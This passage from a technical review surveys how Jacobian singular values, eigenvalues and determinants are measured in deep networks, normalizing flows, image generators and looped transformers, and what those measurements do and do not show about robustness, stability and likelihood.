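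Choosing the initial weights so that the mean squared singular value is about 1 avoids this on average. But a Jacobian with 100 singular values could meet that condition with one value of 10 and 99 zeros. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, 2017) therefore studied a stronger condition, dynamical isometry, in which all the singular values of the input-output Jacobian are close to 1. Sigmoidal networks can achieve it if their initial weight matrices are orthogonal, but ReLU networks cannot. The sigmoidal networks that achieved it learned orders of magnitude faster than networks without it.

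*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018) extended the theory to convolutional networks and used it to train networks with 10,000 layers. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) extended it to residual networks. That paper worked with singular values because the Jacobian is non-normal, which means its singular values and eigenvalues have no simple relation. The theory describes networks before training. Isometry makes a network easier to train, but training changes the Jacobian, so isometry before training does not show that the trained classifier will be robust.

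Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, measured where trained networks most amplify small changes in input. They trained fully connected networks to separate two classes of points in a plane with a circular boundary, then mapped the largest Lyapunov exponent of the hidden layers at each point. In narrow, deep networks, the exponent formed a sharp ridge along the boundary, and the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge. This is expected because a small step across the boundary has to produce a large change in output. The total amplification on the ridge stopped increasing once the network was deep enough to distinguish neighbouring points of opposite classes.

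The ridges faded as the layers got wider. A very wide network can separate the classes by training only its output layer and leaving the hidden weights random. The exponents do not include the output layer, so a wide network can have a flat map of exponents and still have a decision boundary close to the data.

On MNIST, Storm and colleagues used a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each and an accuracy of 98.88%. Images with larger exponents were misclassified more often, and an ensemble of ten such networks was less certain about them. Both results could just mean that these images lie near a decision boundary. They also followed one adversarial attack that turned a 9 into a 4. The exponent was small at the original image, rose as the attack approached the boundary and fell again on the other side. This single example illustrates why a small exponent at an image does not show how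 far away the boundary is.

A neural ODE is a network whose state changes continuously according to a learned differential equation, and a residual network is its discrete-step version. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, tried to make small neural ODEs more robust by training them with a penalty on the largest exponent at each training point. The training data were points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents.

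Penalising the exponent over the whole run, from time 0 to time 10, reduced it almost everywhere but barely changed the classifications, because the final linear layer compensated for the smaller movements. In one of the two networks, penalising it only up to time 2 did change the classifier, widening the band of points to which the network assigned nearly equal probabilities. The shorter penalty also took less computation.

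Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that this improves adversarial robustness, but they report no attack success rates. A wider band means fewer confident mistakes near the boundary and might make attacks easier to detect. However, the boundary is not necessarily further from the data, and an attack only has to cross it to succeed.

### When the altered input stays

The spectral radius describes recovery from a single disturbance to the state. An adversarial example is different if the network uses the input at every step, because the alteration never goes away. Suppose the input changes by a small δ, and let B be the derivative of f with respect to x. Each step adds Bδ to the state and multiplies what the earlier steps added by J. If the spectral radius is below 1, the total shift approaches

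(I + J + J² + …)Bδ = (I − J)⁻¹Bδ.

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves that the sensitivity of the iterated state converges to this formula.

If the input is simply added to the state, B is the identity. For the toy Jacobian, (I − J)⁻¹ has rows (2, 40) and (0, 2), so a permanent change of 0.01 in the second input moves the fixed point by about 0.4. A one-time disturbance to the state would grow at most tenfold and then die out. Replacing the 10 in the toy Jacobian with 0 would leave the eigenvalues unchanged, but the fixed point would then move only twice as far as the input changed.

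Even for a normal matrix, the spectral radius can be misleading. An eigenvalue of 0.99 multiplies a permanent change by 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, while an eigenvalue of −0.99 multiplies it by about 0.5. A single disturbance dies out equally slowly in both cases.

Some looped networks receive x only as their starting state. Labovich proves that if such a network converges to a fixed point with a spectral radius below 1, the influence of small changes in x vanishes exponentially. The network is then perfectly robust to sufficiently small changes because its fixed points do not depend on x, but this also means that the input can only select one of a set of isolated answers. In Labovich's experiments, looped transformers of this kind trained to compute running totals on 32-bit strings solved none of the 512-bit test problems.

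When the network uses x at every step, its answers vary smoothly with the input. Adding normalisation after each step helped keep the spectral radius below 1. The best normalised model beat the best unnormalised one by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess problems. These scores measure how well the models solve puzzles, not how they respond to altered puzzles.

### Equilibrium networks

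A deep equilibrium network uses a numerical solver, rather than a fixed number of layers, to find the fixed point z* = f(z*, x), and computes its prediction from z*. The solver needs more evaluations of f as training proceeds, and if it stops too early, the predictions and training gradients become unreliable.

Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, addressed this by penalising J at the fixed point. Ideally they would have penalised the spectral radius, which governs convergence near the fixed point, but they replaced it with the Frobenius norm because

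spectral radius ≤ spectral norm ≤ Frobenius norm,

and a single random projection is enough to estimate the Frobenius norm. Even power iteration would have taken too much computation, since their ImageNet Jacobian has about 198,000 rows and columns for a single image.

The table shows how many evaluations of f the solver used and how well the networks performed. WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

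| Task | Evaluations, no penalty | Evaluations, with penalty | Result, no penalty | Result, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 30 | 12 | Perplexity 24.0 | Perplexity 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17 | 6 | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| ImageNet, small model | 27 | 14 | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet, large model | 30 | 15 | 77.5% | 76.8% |

The penalty cut the number of evaluations by roughly half or more, at a small loss in accuracy. Stopping the unpenalised networks early hurt performance much more. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 89.1% with six evaluations, and perplexity on WikiText-103 rose to 29.2 with twelve. The penalty also made it possible to train a transformer design that otherwise diverged. During the first 100,000 training steps on WikiText-103, the measured spectral radius stayed under control with the penalty but exploded in an unpenalised network limited to a similar number of evaluations.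 Bai and colleagues add that the penalty reduces the growing instability but does not eliminate it, and that too strong a penalty hurts accuracy.

The Frobenius norm is a loose substitute for the spectral radius. The toy Jacobian has a spectral radius of 0.5 but a Frobenius norm of 10.02. For robustness this is partly an advantage, because penalizing the Frobenius norm also discourages temporary growth, which the spectral radius does not capture. If the penalty reduced the spectral norm of J to 0.5, (I − J)⁻¹ would stretch any vector by at most a factor of two.

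However, the effect of an altered input also depends on B, which the penalty does not constrain. The map f(z, x) = 100x has J = 0 and reaches its fixed point in one step, yet it multiplies every change in the input by 100. Bai and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence about convergence and speed, but they do not show that the penalised networks resist adversarial examples.

### Looped transformers

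Buehlmaier measured the spectral radius and the spectral norm in small looped transformers that keep a fixed fraction of the old state at each step. With random weights, every fixed point the loop reached had a spectral radius below 1 and a spectral norm above 1. When the loop kept 30% of the old state, the average radius was 0.84 and the average norm was 1.88. When it kept 90%, the radius rose to 0.97 and the norm fell to 1.07. The loop that kept 30% is therefore more stable by spectral radius but less stable by spectral norm, which measures the largest possible growth in a single step.

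Disturbances can temporarily grow much more away from the fixed point, because layer normalisation strongly amplifies changes to tokens whose entries are nearly equal. Buehlmaier shrank the spread of the entries to about 0.004 and saw some disturbances grow 147-fold over the next eight steps. Every disturbed run in the test still returned to its original fixed point.

A trained network may also give its answer long before it settles. Buehlmaier trained a looped network to copy a symbol from an earlier position in eight steps. Training lowered the spectral radius at the fixed point from 0.84 to about 0.72, but at the eighth step, where the network gives its answer, the radius was 1.24 for one input and 1.66 for another. Accuracy was 100% after eight steps, 42% after ten and no better than chance from twelve onwards, so the network could no longer give the right answer at the fixed point, even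 though that point was very stable. Buehlmaier notes that sensitivity at a finite depth depends on the product of the step Jacobians, and that the distance of the spectral radius from 1 does not measure robustness.

In language models, eigenvalues also fail to reflect how strongly earlier tokens influence later ones. Causal attention lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the Jacobian is block triangular, and Buehlmaier proves that its eigenvalues are those of the blocks that map each token to itself. Suppose the second coordinate of the toy example belongs to an early token and the first to a later one. The entry of 10 is then the early token's influence on the later one, and raising it to 1,000 would leave both eigenvalues at 0.5. An attacker who edits part of a model's prompt relies on this kind of influence.

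Buehlmaier's trained models have at most 32 numbers per token. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (Li, 2026) studied a far larger looped model, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn, and compared the spectral radius with the damage from rounding the weights to four bits. Huginn passes its state through a linear layer, the adapter, at the start of every step. Rounding the adapter alone left only 10.5% of the model's token predictions unchanged. Rounding all 16 weight matrices in the rest of the loop left 87.9% unchanged.

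When Li rounded the adapter, the average spectral radius after 32 steps rose from 1.064 to 1.145, and the number of prompts with a radius above 1 rose from 9 out of 30 to all 30. If a disturbance grew at a constant rate for 32 steps, it would become about 7 times larger with a radius of 1.064 and about 76 times larger with a radius of 1.145. The Jacobian changes from step to step, so these figures are only illustrative.

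A one-step sensitivity test did not reveal the problem, because small random changes to each layer's input affected the adapter's output less than the output of any of the other 16 matrices. The damage came largely from errors fed back through the state at every step. When Li removed the accumulated error from the state before each use of the rounded adapter, agreement with the original model rose from 10.4% to 69.2%.

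A second looped model, with 1.4 billion parameters, failed differently. Rounding its weights reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems to zero, but the distance between its state and the original model's stopped growing after about four further steps. The rounded model had apparently settled near a different fixed point, which was stable but gave wrong answers. Neither result measures adversarial robustness, because Li altered the weights and not the prompts. But a rounding error affects every step, as does an altered input that the loop keeps using, and both can move the fixed point without making it unstable.

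### Denoisers

In the image generators that Graikos and colleagues studied, high sensitivity goes with better pictures. At each step, the denoiser receives a noisy image and predicts the clean one. For an ideal denoiser,

J = t/(1 − t)² × (covariance of the possible clean images),

where t is the weight of the clean image in the noisy mixture, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. A large eigenvalue therefore marks a direction in which the clean images consistent with the noisy input differ a lot. Sensitivity in that direction reflects a real ambiguity, not a fault in the network.

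Graikos and colleagues compared three models trained on ImageNet: a small transformer (SiT-S), a larger one (SiT-XL), and a version of SiT-XL trained with an additional objective. They added noise to 100 photographs at each of 19 levels and estimated the ten leading eigenvalues (strictly, amounts of stretching). They used ten rounds of block power iteration, which works like the repeated-QR loop above, using the same J in every round.

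Models that generated better images had larger leading eigenvalues, especially at high and medium noise levels, although the models' average denoising errors were almost the same. In a SiT-S model, the top 100 eigenvalues decayed exponentially, so a few directions accounted for most of the response.

Three models are too few to separate the effect of the eigenvalues from that of size or training method, so Graikos and colleagues also changed the spectrum directly. They measured picture quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. Training SiT-S to respond more strongly along its own prediction errors, which tend to align with the leading eigenvectors, raised the top eigenvalues and improved the FID from 59.8 to 54.4. A mild penalty on the response to random changes improved the FID to 56.1 without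 changing the top ten eigenvalues, so the leading eigenvalues are not the only influence on quality. Combining the two methods improved the FID to 52.4, while a stronger penalty on random changes worsened it to 63.2.

These eigenvalues describe one prediction by the denoiser, not the growth of a disturbance over the whole process. A generator moves only part of the way towards each prediction. If a deterministic sampler increases t by a small amount h, the Jacobian of that step is

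I + h(J − I)/(1 − t).

A disturbance keeps its length in a direction with eigenvalue 1, grows in directions with larger eigenvalues, and shrinks in directions with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. With 250 equal steps and t = 0.4, an eigenvalue of 5 stretches a disturbance by only 2.7% in one step. The total effect of a change in the starting noise depends on the product of all 250 step Jacobians, a product that Graikos and colleagues did not measure.

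Graikos and colleagues did find a sign that greater sensitivity has a drawback. Generators often use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the requested kind of object at every step. Strengthening the response along the prediction errors improved the FID by 5.4 points without guidance, but by only 1.4 points, from 30.6 to 29.2, with moderate guidance. They suggest that guidance amplifies the added sensitivity, so that errors build up from step to step. The difference between the two improvements was smaller when the generator took 20 steps instead of 250, which fits that explanation, although they did not track the errors.

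## Determinants and volume change in generative models and classifiers

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that gives every image an exact probability density. The formula for that density includes the determinant of the network's Jacobian, so the usual method of training a flow requires the determinant, whereas training a denoiser does not. Researchers have also used determinants and volume factors to study classifiers and other kinds of image generator. However, the determinant has serious weaknesses as a measure of robustness.

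### Cancellation, underflow and zeros

Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and its Jacobian has 500 singular values of 10 and 500 of 0.1. The absolute value of the determinant is 1, the same as for a network that copies its input, but a small input change in any of 500 directions grows tenfold.

If all 1,000 singular values are 0.9, every change shrinks by 10%, but the determinant is about 10⁻⁴⁶. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer returns zero, which would normally mean that the network flattens some direction completely. Adding the logarithms of the singular values avoids this problem and gives −105. Dividing by 1,000 and exponentiating gives the typical stretch, 0.9. For the first network, the same calculation gives a typical stretch of 1, which still does not show the tenfold growth.

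If any singular value is zero, the determinant is zero, regardless of the other values. Some studies therefore leave zeros out of the product, but this can make the measure jump. As one singular value falls from 0.001 to 10⁻¹², the sum of the natural logarithms falls by about 21. If that value then reaches exactly zero and is left out, the sum rises by about 28.

### Why flows need the determinant

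A flow F maps an image x to a latent vector z = F(x) of the same length. Training adjusts F so that the latent vectors of real images look like samples from a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian. To generate an image, one draws z from the Gaussian and runs F backwards. The density of an image under the flow is

log p(x) = log p_Z(F(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

This is the change-of-variables formula. If F(x) = 2x, with a single input, an interval of width 0.1 around x maps to an interval of width 0.2 around z. Both intervals must contain the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at z. With more inputs, the ratio of the densities is the factor by which F scales volume near x.

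Without the determinant, a flow could maximise the formula by squeezing every image towards z = 0, where the Gaussian is highest. The volume term counteracts this because squeezing makes the determinant small. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol et al., 2020) points out that the volume term affects small singular values most, because it is the sum of the logarithms of the singular values. Raising a singular value of 0.01 by 0.001 adds 0.095 to the log-likelihood, while raising one of 10 equally adds only 0.0001. The Gaussian term discourages very large singular values by keeping the outputs small. Both effects act only around the training images.

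### Coupling layers and residual flows

Factorising a large Jacobian at every training step would take too long, so most flows consist of layers with easy determinants. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and leaves a unchanged. It replaces b with

b′ = b × exp(s(a)) + t(a),

where s and t are ordinary neural networks and the multiplication is entry by entry. The layer is easy to invert because a is still available, so one can recompute s(a) and t(a), subtract and divide. The Jacobian is triangular, with ones and the values exp(s(a)) on its diagonal. The log-determinant is therefore just the sum of the entries of s(a), which the layer has already computed. The flow shuffles or mixes the entries between layers so that every entry eventually changes, and the layers' log-determinants add up.

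A layer of this kind is called affine, and a layer without the scaling factor is called additive. The Jacobian of an additive layer has a determinant of exactly 1, but the layer can still be very sensitive to its input. For example, if each half of the input is a single number and t(a) = 10a, the Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (10, 1), and its spectral norm is about 10.1.

Residual flows, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, use layers of the form x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Repeating x ← y − g(x) recovers a layer's input from its output y, and it converges because g shrinks differences. The layers' determinants have no simple formula, so residual flows estimate them from the same series of traces used for other large Jacobians. Stopping the series at a fixed term would bias the estimate, so they stop at a random term and reweight the terms they compute. For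 example, if the program flips a coin after each term to decide whether to continue, it reaches term k with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. Multiplying each computed term k by 2ᵏ⁻¹ makes the estimate equal the full series on average.

The reweighting adds noise. With the coin-flip rule, the variance can become infinite if the Jacobian of g has eigenvalues above about 0.71 in magnitude. Stopping less often or always computing the first few terms can reduce the noise.

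### Inverses that explode

Rounding errors can prevent a computer from accurately inverting a flow that is mathematically invertible. If the flow's Jacobian has singular values σᵢ, the inverse's Jacobian has singular values 1/σᵢ, so running the flow backwards can multiply rounding errors by up to 1/σ_min. Behrmann and colleagues call this an exploding inverse when 1/σ_min can become arbitrarily large.

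In a toy example, each layer keeps the first of two inputs and replaces the second with 0.1 times itself plus 0.123456789. The condition number grows tenfold with every layer. After eight or nine layers in 32-bit arithmetic, the starting value of the second input affects the output by less than the rounding error, so it is lost. If the layers only add the constant, almost nothing is lost.

Behrmann and colleagues also proved that additive layers have finite Lipschitz constants in both directions over all inputs, while affine layers do not. In an affine layer, a small change in a rescales b, and the effect grows without limit as b gets larger. An affine flow may therefore work on its training images and fail elsewhere.

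They tested this on two flows trained on CIFAR-10: Glow, which uses affine coupling layers, and a residual flow. They ran 10,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset forwards and then backwards through each flow, and measured how far each result was from the original image.

| Images | Glow: share with infinite error | Glow: mean error of the rest | Residual flow: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
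| Random noise, three kinds | 100% | none left | 0.0019 to 0.017 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |

The residual flow never produced an infinite error, but it was far less precise than Glow on CIFAR-10, presumably because it inverts each layer approximately. Its mean error varied nearly fortyfold between kinds of image but never exceeded 0.073.

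Computing Glow's log-likelihood requires only the forward pass, so the change-of-variables formula can return a plausible value even for an image that Glow cannot reconstruct. Behrmann and colleagues argue that this value is meaningless because the formula applies only to invertible maps.

Some failures occurred much closer to the training data. An affine flow trained on CIFAR-10 became unstable on images it had generated. Its likelihood on test images did not reveal the instability. It scored 3.51 bits per dimension (the negative log-likelihood in bits, divided by the number of pixel values, so lower is better), while a stable additive flow scored 3.55. Restricting the scaling factors to between 0.5 and 1 removed the instability on generated images and gave a score of 3.50. Flows are usually trained on images with a little noise added to each pixel value. By searching within the range of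 that noise, Behrmann and colleagues also found versions of training images that a flow trained on faces could not reconstruct.

Invertible classifiers can fail in the same way. Their advantage is that they need less memory to train, because the program can recompute each layer's activations from its output instead of storing them. If the inverse explodes, the recomputed activations are wrong and so are the gradients. Behrmann and colleagues trained invertible classifiers on CIFAR-10 with no penalty, with a finite-difference penalty on stretching in both directions, or with the flow objective added to the loss with a small weight.

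| Layers | Penalty | Accuracy | Reconstruction error | Smallest singular value | Largest singular value | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | None | 89.73% | 0.043 | 0.061 | 4,400 | 72,000 |
| Additive | Finite difference | 89.71% | 0.0011 | 0.087 | 26 | 300 |
| Additive | Flow objective | 89.52% | 0.00099 | 0.039 | 66 | 1,700 |
| Affine | None | 89.07% | Infinite | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1,700 | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |
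| Affine | Finite difference | 89.47% | 0.00096 | 0.096 | 15 | 160 |
| Affine | Flow objective | 89.71% | 0.0013 | 0.035 | 77 | 2,200 |

The condition number clearly identifies the network that failed, but the smallest singular value explains the failure. The inverse of the unpenalised affine network could multiply a rounding error by about 5 × 10¹¹. For the unpenalised additive network the factor was only about 16, and its condition number was high mainly because its forward pass strongly amplified changes. Forward amplification matters more for an attack on the input, so the additive network might well be easier to fool, despite its more stable inverse. Behrmann and colleagues were studying inversion, and the table does not show whether this is the case.

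The failure could easily go undetected in the determinant. In a network with 3,072 inputs, a singular value of 1.9 × 10⁻¹² lowers the log-determinant by 27. Raising each of the other 3,071 singular values by 0.9% would cancel this drop. Even without that increase, the flow's likelihood would change by only about 0.013 bits per dimension.

### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

Generative models can assign higher densities to images unlike their training data than to images like it, which makes density an unreliable way to recognise unfamiliar images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports this for several pairs of datasets. A small version of Glow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, scored 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on the SVHN photographs of house numbers, where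 a lower score means a higher density. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the density of a house number was typically about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher. A flow trained on FashionMNIST clothing likewise scored 2.958 on clothing and 1.833 on handwritten digits.

The effect was not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the flow trained on CIFAR-10.

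At first the determinant seemed responsible, because when Nalisnick and colleagues separated the two terms of the formula, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. They also noted that the volume term rewards a flow for being sensitive to its input, whereas the Jacobian penalties of Rifai and colleagues and others discourage such sensitivity.

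They then trained a version of Glow with additive layers, in which the determinant is the same for every image. Images of house numbers still had the higher likelihood. The same reversal appeared in two kinds of generative model that do not use the change-of-variables formula. Variation in the determinant can therefore contribute to the problem, but it isn't necessary for it.

The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues propose is that the house numbers lie inside the range of the CIFAR-10 images. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around the average. If the log-density curves downwards from a peak near that average, images that stay closer to it have a higher density. To second order, the difference in average log-likelihood is

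½ tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p)],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, and Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariances of the unfamiliar and the training images. If H is negative and Σ_q is smaller, the result is positive. Consistent with this, making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets.

Nalisnick and colleagues say that the result holds for any parameters of the constant-volume Glow. That seems too strong, because their calculation sets the network's second derivatives to zero, although the networks inside its additive layers are nonlinear. The greying experiment is better evidence. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) later described the pattern similarly, noting that the unfamiliar data with higher likelihood tend to be simpler than the training data.

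Exploding inverses probably do not explain the house-number result, because the Glow model that Behrmann and colleagues tested inverted images of house numbers as accurately as it inverted CIFAR-10 images.

A point can also have high density without being typical. A sample from a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions almost always lies about 55 units from the centre. The density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at that distance, yet almost no samples fall near it. Similarly, a uniformly grey image can have a very high density even if it resembles nothing in the training set.

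Densities also depend on how the images are encoded. Suppose each brightness value is stored as its square. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of a uniform image of brightness 0.1 rises by a factor of 9 per pixel value relative to that of a uniform image of brightness 0.9, or by about 10²⁹³¹ for the whole image. This change is far larger than the gap between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, even though the new encoding doesn't alter how either image looks.

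### Volume near decision boundaries

Training a classifier does not require determinants, but volume factors can show where the classifier spreads its inputs apart. In 1999, Amari and Wu proposed improving support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, by expanding space near their decision boundaries. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, asked whether neural networks learn to do this on their own.

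Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured the volume factor of the map from an image to a hidden layer. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, that map has 3,072 inputs and 512 outputs, so JᵀJ has at least 2,560 zero eigenvalues and its determinant is zero everywhere. They therefore used the square root of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues, which equals the volume factor √det(JJᵀ) and ignores input directions that do not change the layer's output to first order. They confirmed that J had full rank, so the product had the same number of factors for every image.

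In very wide networks with random weights, the volume factor provably depends only on the length of the input vector, so any relation to the decision boundary must come from training. When small networks were trained to separate points on either side of a wavy line, the volume factor developed peaks along the line. When one MNIST digit was gradually blended into another, the volume factor rose around the middle of the path, near the boundary, and was lower at the real digits. A ResNet-34 with 92% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, most strongly in its last block. It also expanded volume near boundaries that were in the wrong place.

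Blends of two photographs are not realistic images, and these paths cover very little of the input space. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues therefore also tested artificial digits designed to be ambiguous and found that their volume factors were larger on average than those of clean digits.

The pattern also depends on the training method. Barlow Twins and SimCLR both train networks without labels, but the pattern appeared only in the network trained with Barlow Twins. In the SimCLR network, the volume factor dipped at the boundaries. SimCLR compares features after scaling them to unit length, and Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect that this makes ordinary distance the wrong measure for its features.

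Adding logarithms of singular values was necessary because the products were too small to compute directly. On MNIST, with longer training or other settings, some eigenvalues fell below 10⁻³²⁰, near the limit of even 64-bit arithmetic. Discarding the smallest eigenvalues would avoid the problem but might hide the expansion at the boundary. The calculation for a single image on a ResNet-50 took more than 80 GB of memory. The Jacobian would fill only about 25 MB, so most of the memory was presumably used to process many rows at once.

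As a measure of robustness, the volume factor has the same limitation as the ridges that Storm and colleagues found. It shows that a network is sensitive near a boundary, but not how far the boundary is from real images. It also cannot distinguish a slight expansion in every direction from a large one in a single direction. Raising all 512 singular values by 1% multiplies the volume factor by 163, and so does multiplying only the largest by 163, though the second change would leave the network much easier to attack than the first.

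Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave open whether the expansion improves accuracy on new data, and acknowledge that it could make a network too sensitive. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) studied a related quantity, the volume of a thin region around the decision boundary. For convolutional networks trained with different amounts of dropout, generalisation was best around a local minimum of this volume near the training data. For fully connected networks, the relationship between volume and generalisation varied between datasets and between optimisers.

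### Local scaling in image generators

Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2025), in *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, applied a volume measure to generators such as Stable Diffusion. They define local scaling as

ψ = Σ log σᵢ,

where the sum covers the non-zero singular values of the Jacobian from latent vector to image. If the latent vectors are spread uniformly and no two produce the same image, the density of the generated images is proportional to e^(−ψ). The sign is the reverse of that in a flow, because the generator maps latent vectors to images. Where it stretches space, it spreads the same probability over more images.

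For Stable Diffusion's decoder, which turns a latent vector into pixels, ψ was low for simple photographs focused on one subject and high for visually complex ones. In tests on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring and loss of contrast lowered ψ, while added noise raised it. If ψ is read as a negative log-likelihood, this matches the higher likelihoods that flows assign to greyer and simpler images. The average ψ also distinguished 100 prompts whose images the model had memorised from 100 ordinary prompts.

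A low ψ did not always indicate a good image. When Humayun and colleagues moved away from the region between the latent vectors of a cat, a dog and a fox, the images gradually broke down, even though ψ was lower outside that region than inside it. Diversity was highest at intermediate values of ψ.

To test whether changing ψ changes the images, they trained a second network to predict which range of ψ a latent vector belonged to. They then steered generation with this network's gradients, which avoided differentiating the Jacobian itself. Steering towards higher ψ added texture and background detail and generally increased diversity, while steering towards lower ψ blurred the images.

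The decoder's full Jacobian is too large for routine use, so Humayun and colleagues multiplied it by a fixed random matrix that reduces the image to 120 numbers, and used the singular values of the result. This matrix does not select the 120 most stretched directions. If many directions matter, all 120 singular values are close to the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. That appears to have happened, because the effective rank of the reduced matrix was about 119 out of 120 during generation. Local scaling, the sum of the logarithms of the singular values, is then about 120 times the logarithm of any one of them, so in these experiments it probably measured total stretching more than volume.

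No version of the determinant depends on which directions the network stretches. *Geometric Decoupling* (2026), a paper on instability in latent generative models, therefore combines local scaling with the rate at which the most stretched direction turns as the latent vector moves. Calculating this rate requires a consistent choice of sign for the eigenvector that gives the direction, because v and −v are equally valid.

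### Choosing directions instead of volume

*JIVE*, from September 2026, uses individual singular vectors to make a generator's images more varied. It takes the Jacobian of the generator's one-step prediction of the final image. It then moves the starting noise a fixed distance in a random direction within the space spanned by the directions this Jacobian stretches most, and generates as usual.

The paper contrasts this with OSCAR, which pushes a batch of images apart to increase the volume they span. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the possible outputs lie in 16 clusters around a ring, and eight samples start near the centre. Increasing the volume pushes the samples outwards, but they would have moved that way anyway, so many still end up in the same clusters. The most stretched direction runs around the ring, and pushing the samples in that direction sends most of them to new clusters.

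A larger test generated 16 images for each of 1,632 prompts with FLUX.1-schnell, which needs only four steps to produce an image. CADS, the other method in the table, adds noise to the model's representation of the prompt. The Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct images among the 16.

| Method | Vendi score (image features) | Average pixel distance | Image quality (CLIP-IQA) | Human preference (HPSv2) |
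|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.23 | 310 | 0.671 | 29.7 |
| OSCAR | 3.26 | 313 | 0.666 | 29.7 |
| JIVE | 4.40 | 442 | 0.612 | 26.9 |
| CADS | 5.08 | 338 | 0.679 | 28.6 |
| JIVE with CADS | 5.26 | 378 | 0.667 | 28.0 |

JIVE changed the pixels most, but CADS produced more varied content and better images. As in classifiers, the direction that moves the output furthest may not be the one that changes its meaning most. JIVE did better relative to CADS when the generator took only one step. With four images per prompt, the two methods had nearly equal Vendi scores (2.27 for JIVE and 2.24 for CADS), but JIVE's images matched the prompts more closely, scoring 0.672 against 0.583 on a test of whether the requested objects appear as described.

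A single multiplication by JᵀJ was enough to turn a random vector into a good direction. Afterwards, 62% of the vector's squared length lay along the top singular vector and 92% along the top four. Before the multiplication, the expected share along the top singular vector is 0.0015%. Multiplying by J alone took about half as long but put only 3% along the top singular vector.

Repeatedly multiplying by J alone leads to the top eigenvector, so this method, which needs less computation, works best when that eigenvector agrees with the top right singular vector. JIVE compared the two in 500 cases per model. They agreed closely in models that generate images in many steps, but less well in distilled models, which are trained to imitate a slower model in a few steps. In the distilled models, the eigenvector was closer to the left singular vector, the output direction, than to the right one. The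 toy Jacobian with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) is an extreme case. Its only eigenvector direction, (1, 0), almost coincides with the top left singular vector but is nearly perpendicular to the right one, and J halves any change along it.

The agreement in many-step models lends some support to Graikos and colleagues, who treated the Jacobians of such denoisers as symmetric. But JIVE measured this agreement only at the start of generation, when the input is pure noise. An ideal denoiser's Jacobian is zero at that point, so the result may not hold at the later stages where Graikos and colleagues measured their eigenvalues.

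## Jacobian measurements inside open-weight language models

Tokens are discrete, so researchers differentiate a language model with respect to vectors inside it. Some use the token embeddings at the bottom of the network, and others use the hidden states further up in the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer takes as input and adds to. In Llama 3.1 8B this vector has 4,096 entries at every layer, so the Jacobian of a layer's output with respect to its input at the same position is square and has eigenvalues as well as singular values.

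To first order, replacing token a with token b changes the output by J(e_b − e_a), where J is the Jacobian and e_a and e_b are the two tokens' embeddings. This approximation is accurate only if J stays nearly constant between the embeddings, which can be far apart. Many studies don't replace tokens and instead measure how the layers stretch small changes in their input vectors. These measurements alone do not show that a model is brittle. Other studies change the model's input and measure what it writes or what probability it gives to an answer.

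### Layer spectra

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They ran 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text through each model and recorded the last token's hidden state before each layer. They then fed that state, on its own, into a copy of the layer and differentiated the output. They averaged each layer's 1,000 Jacobians before computing the eigenvalues.

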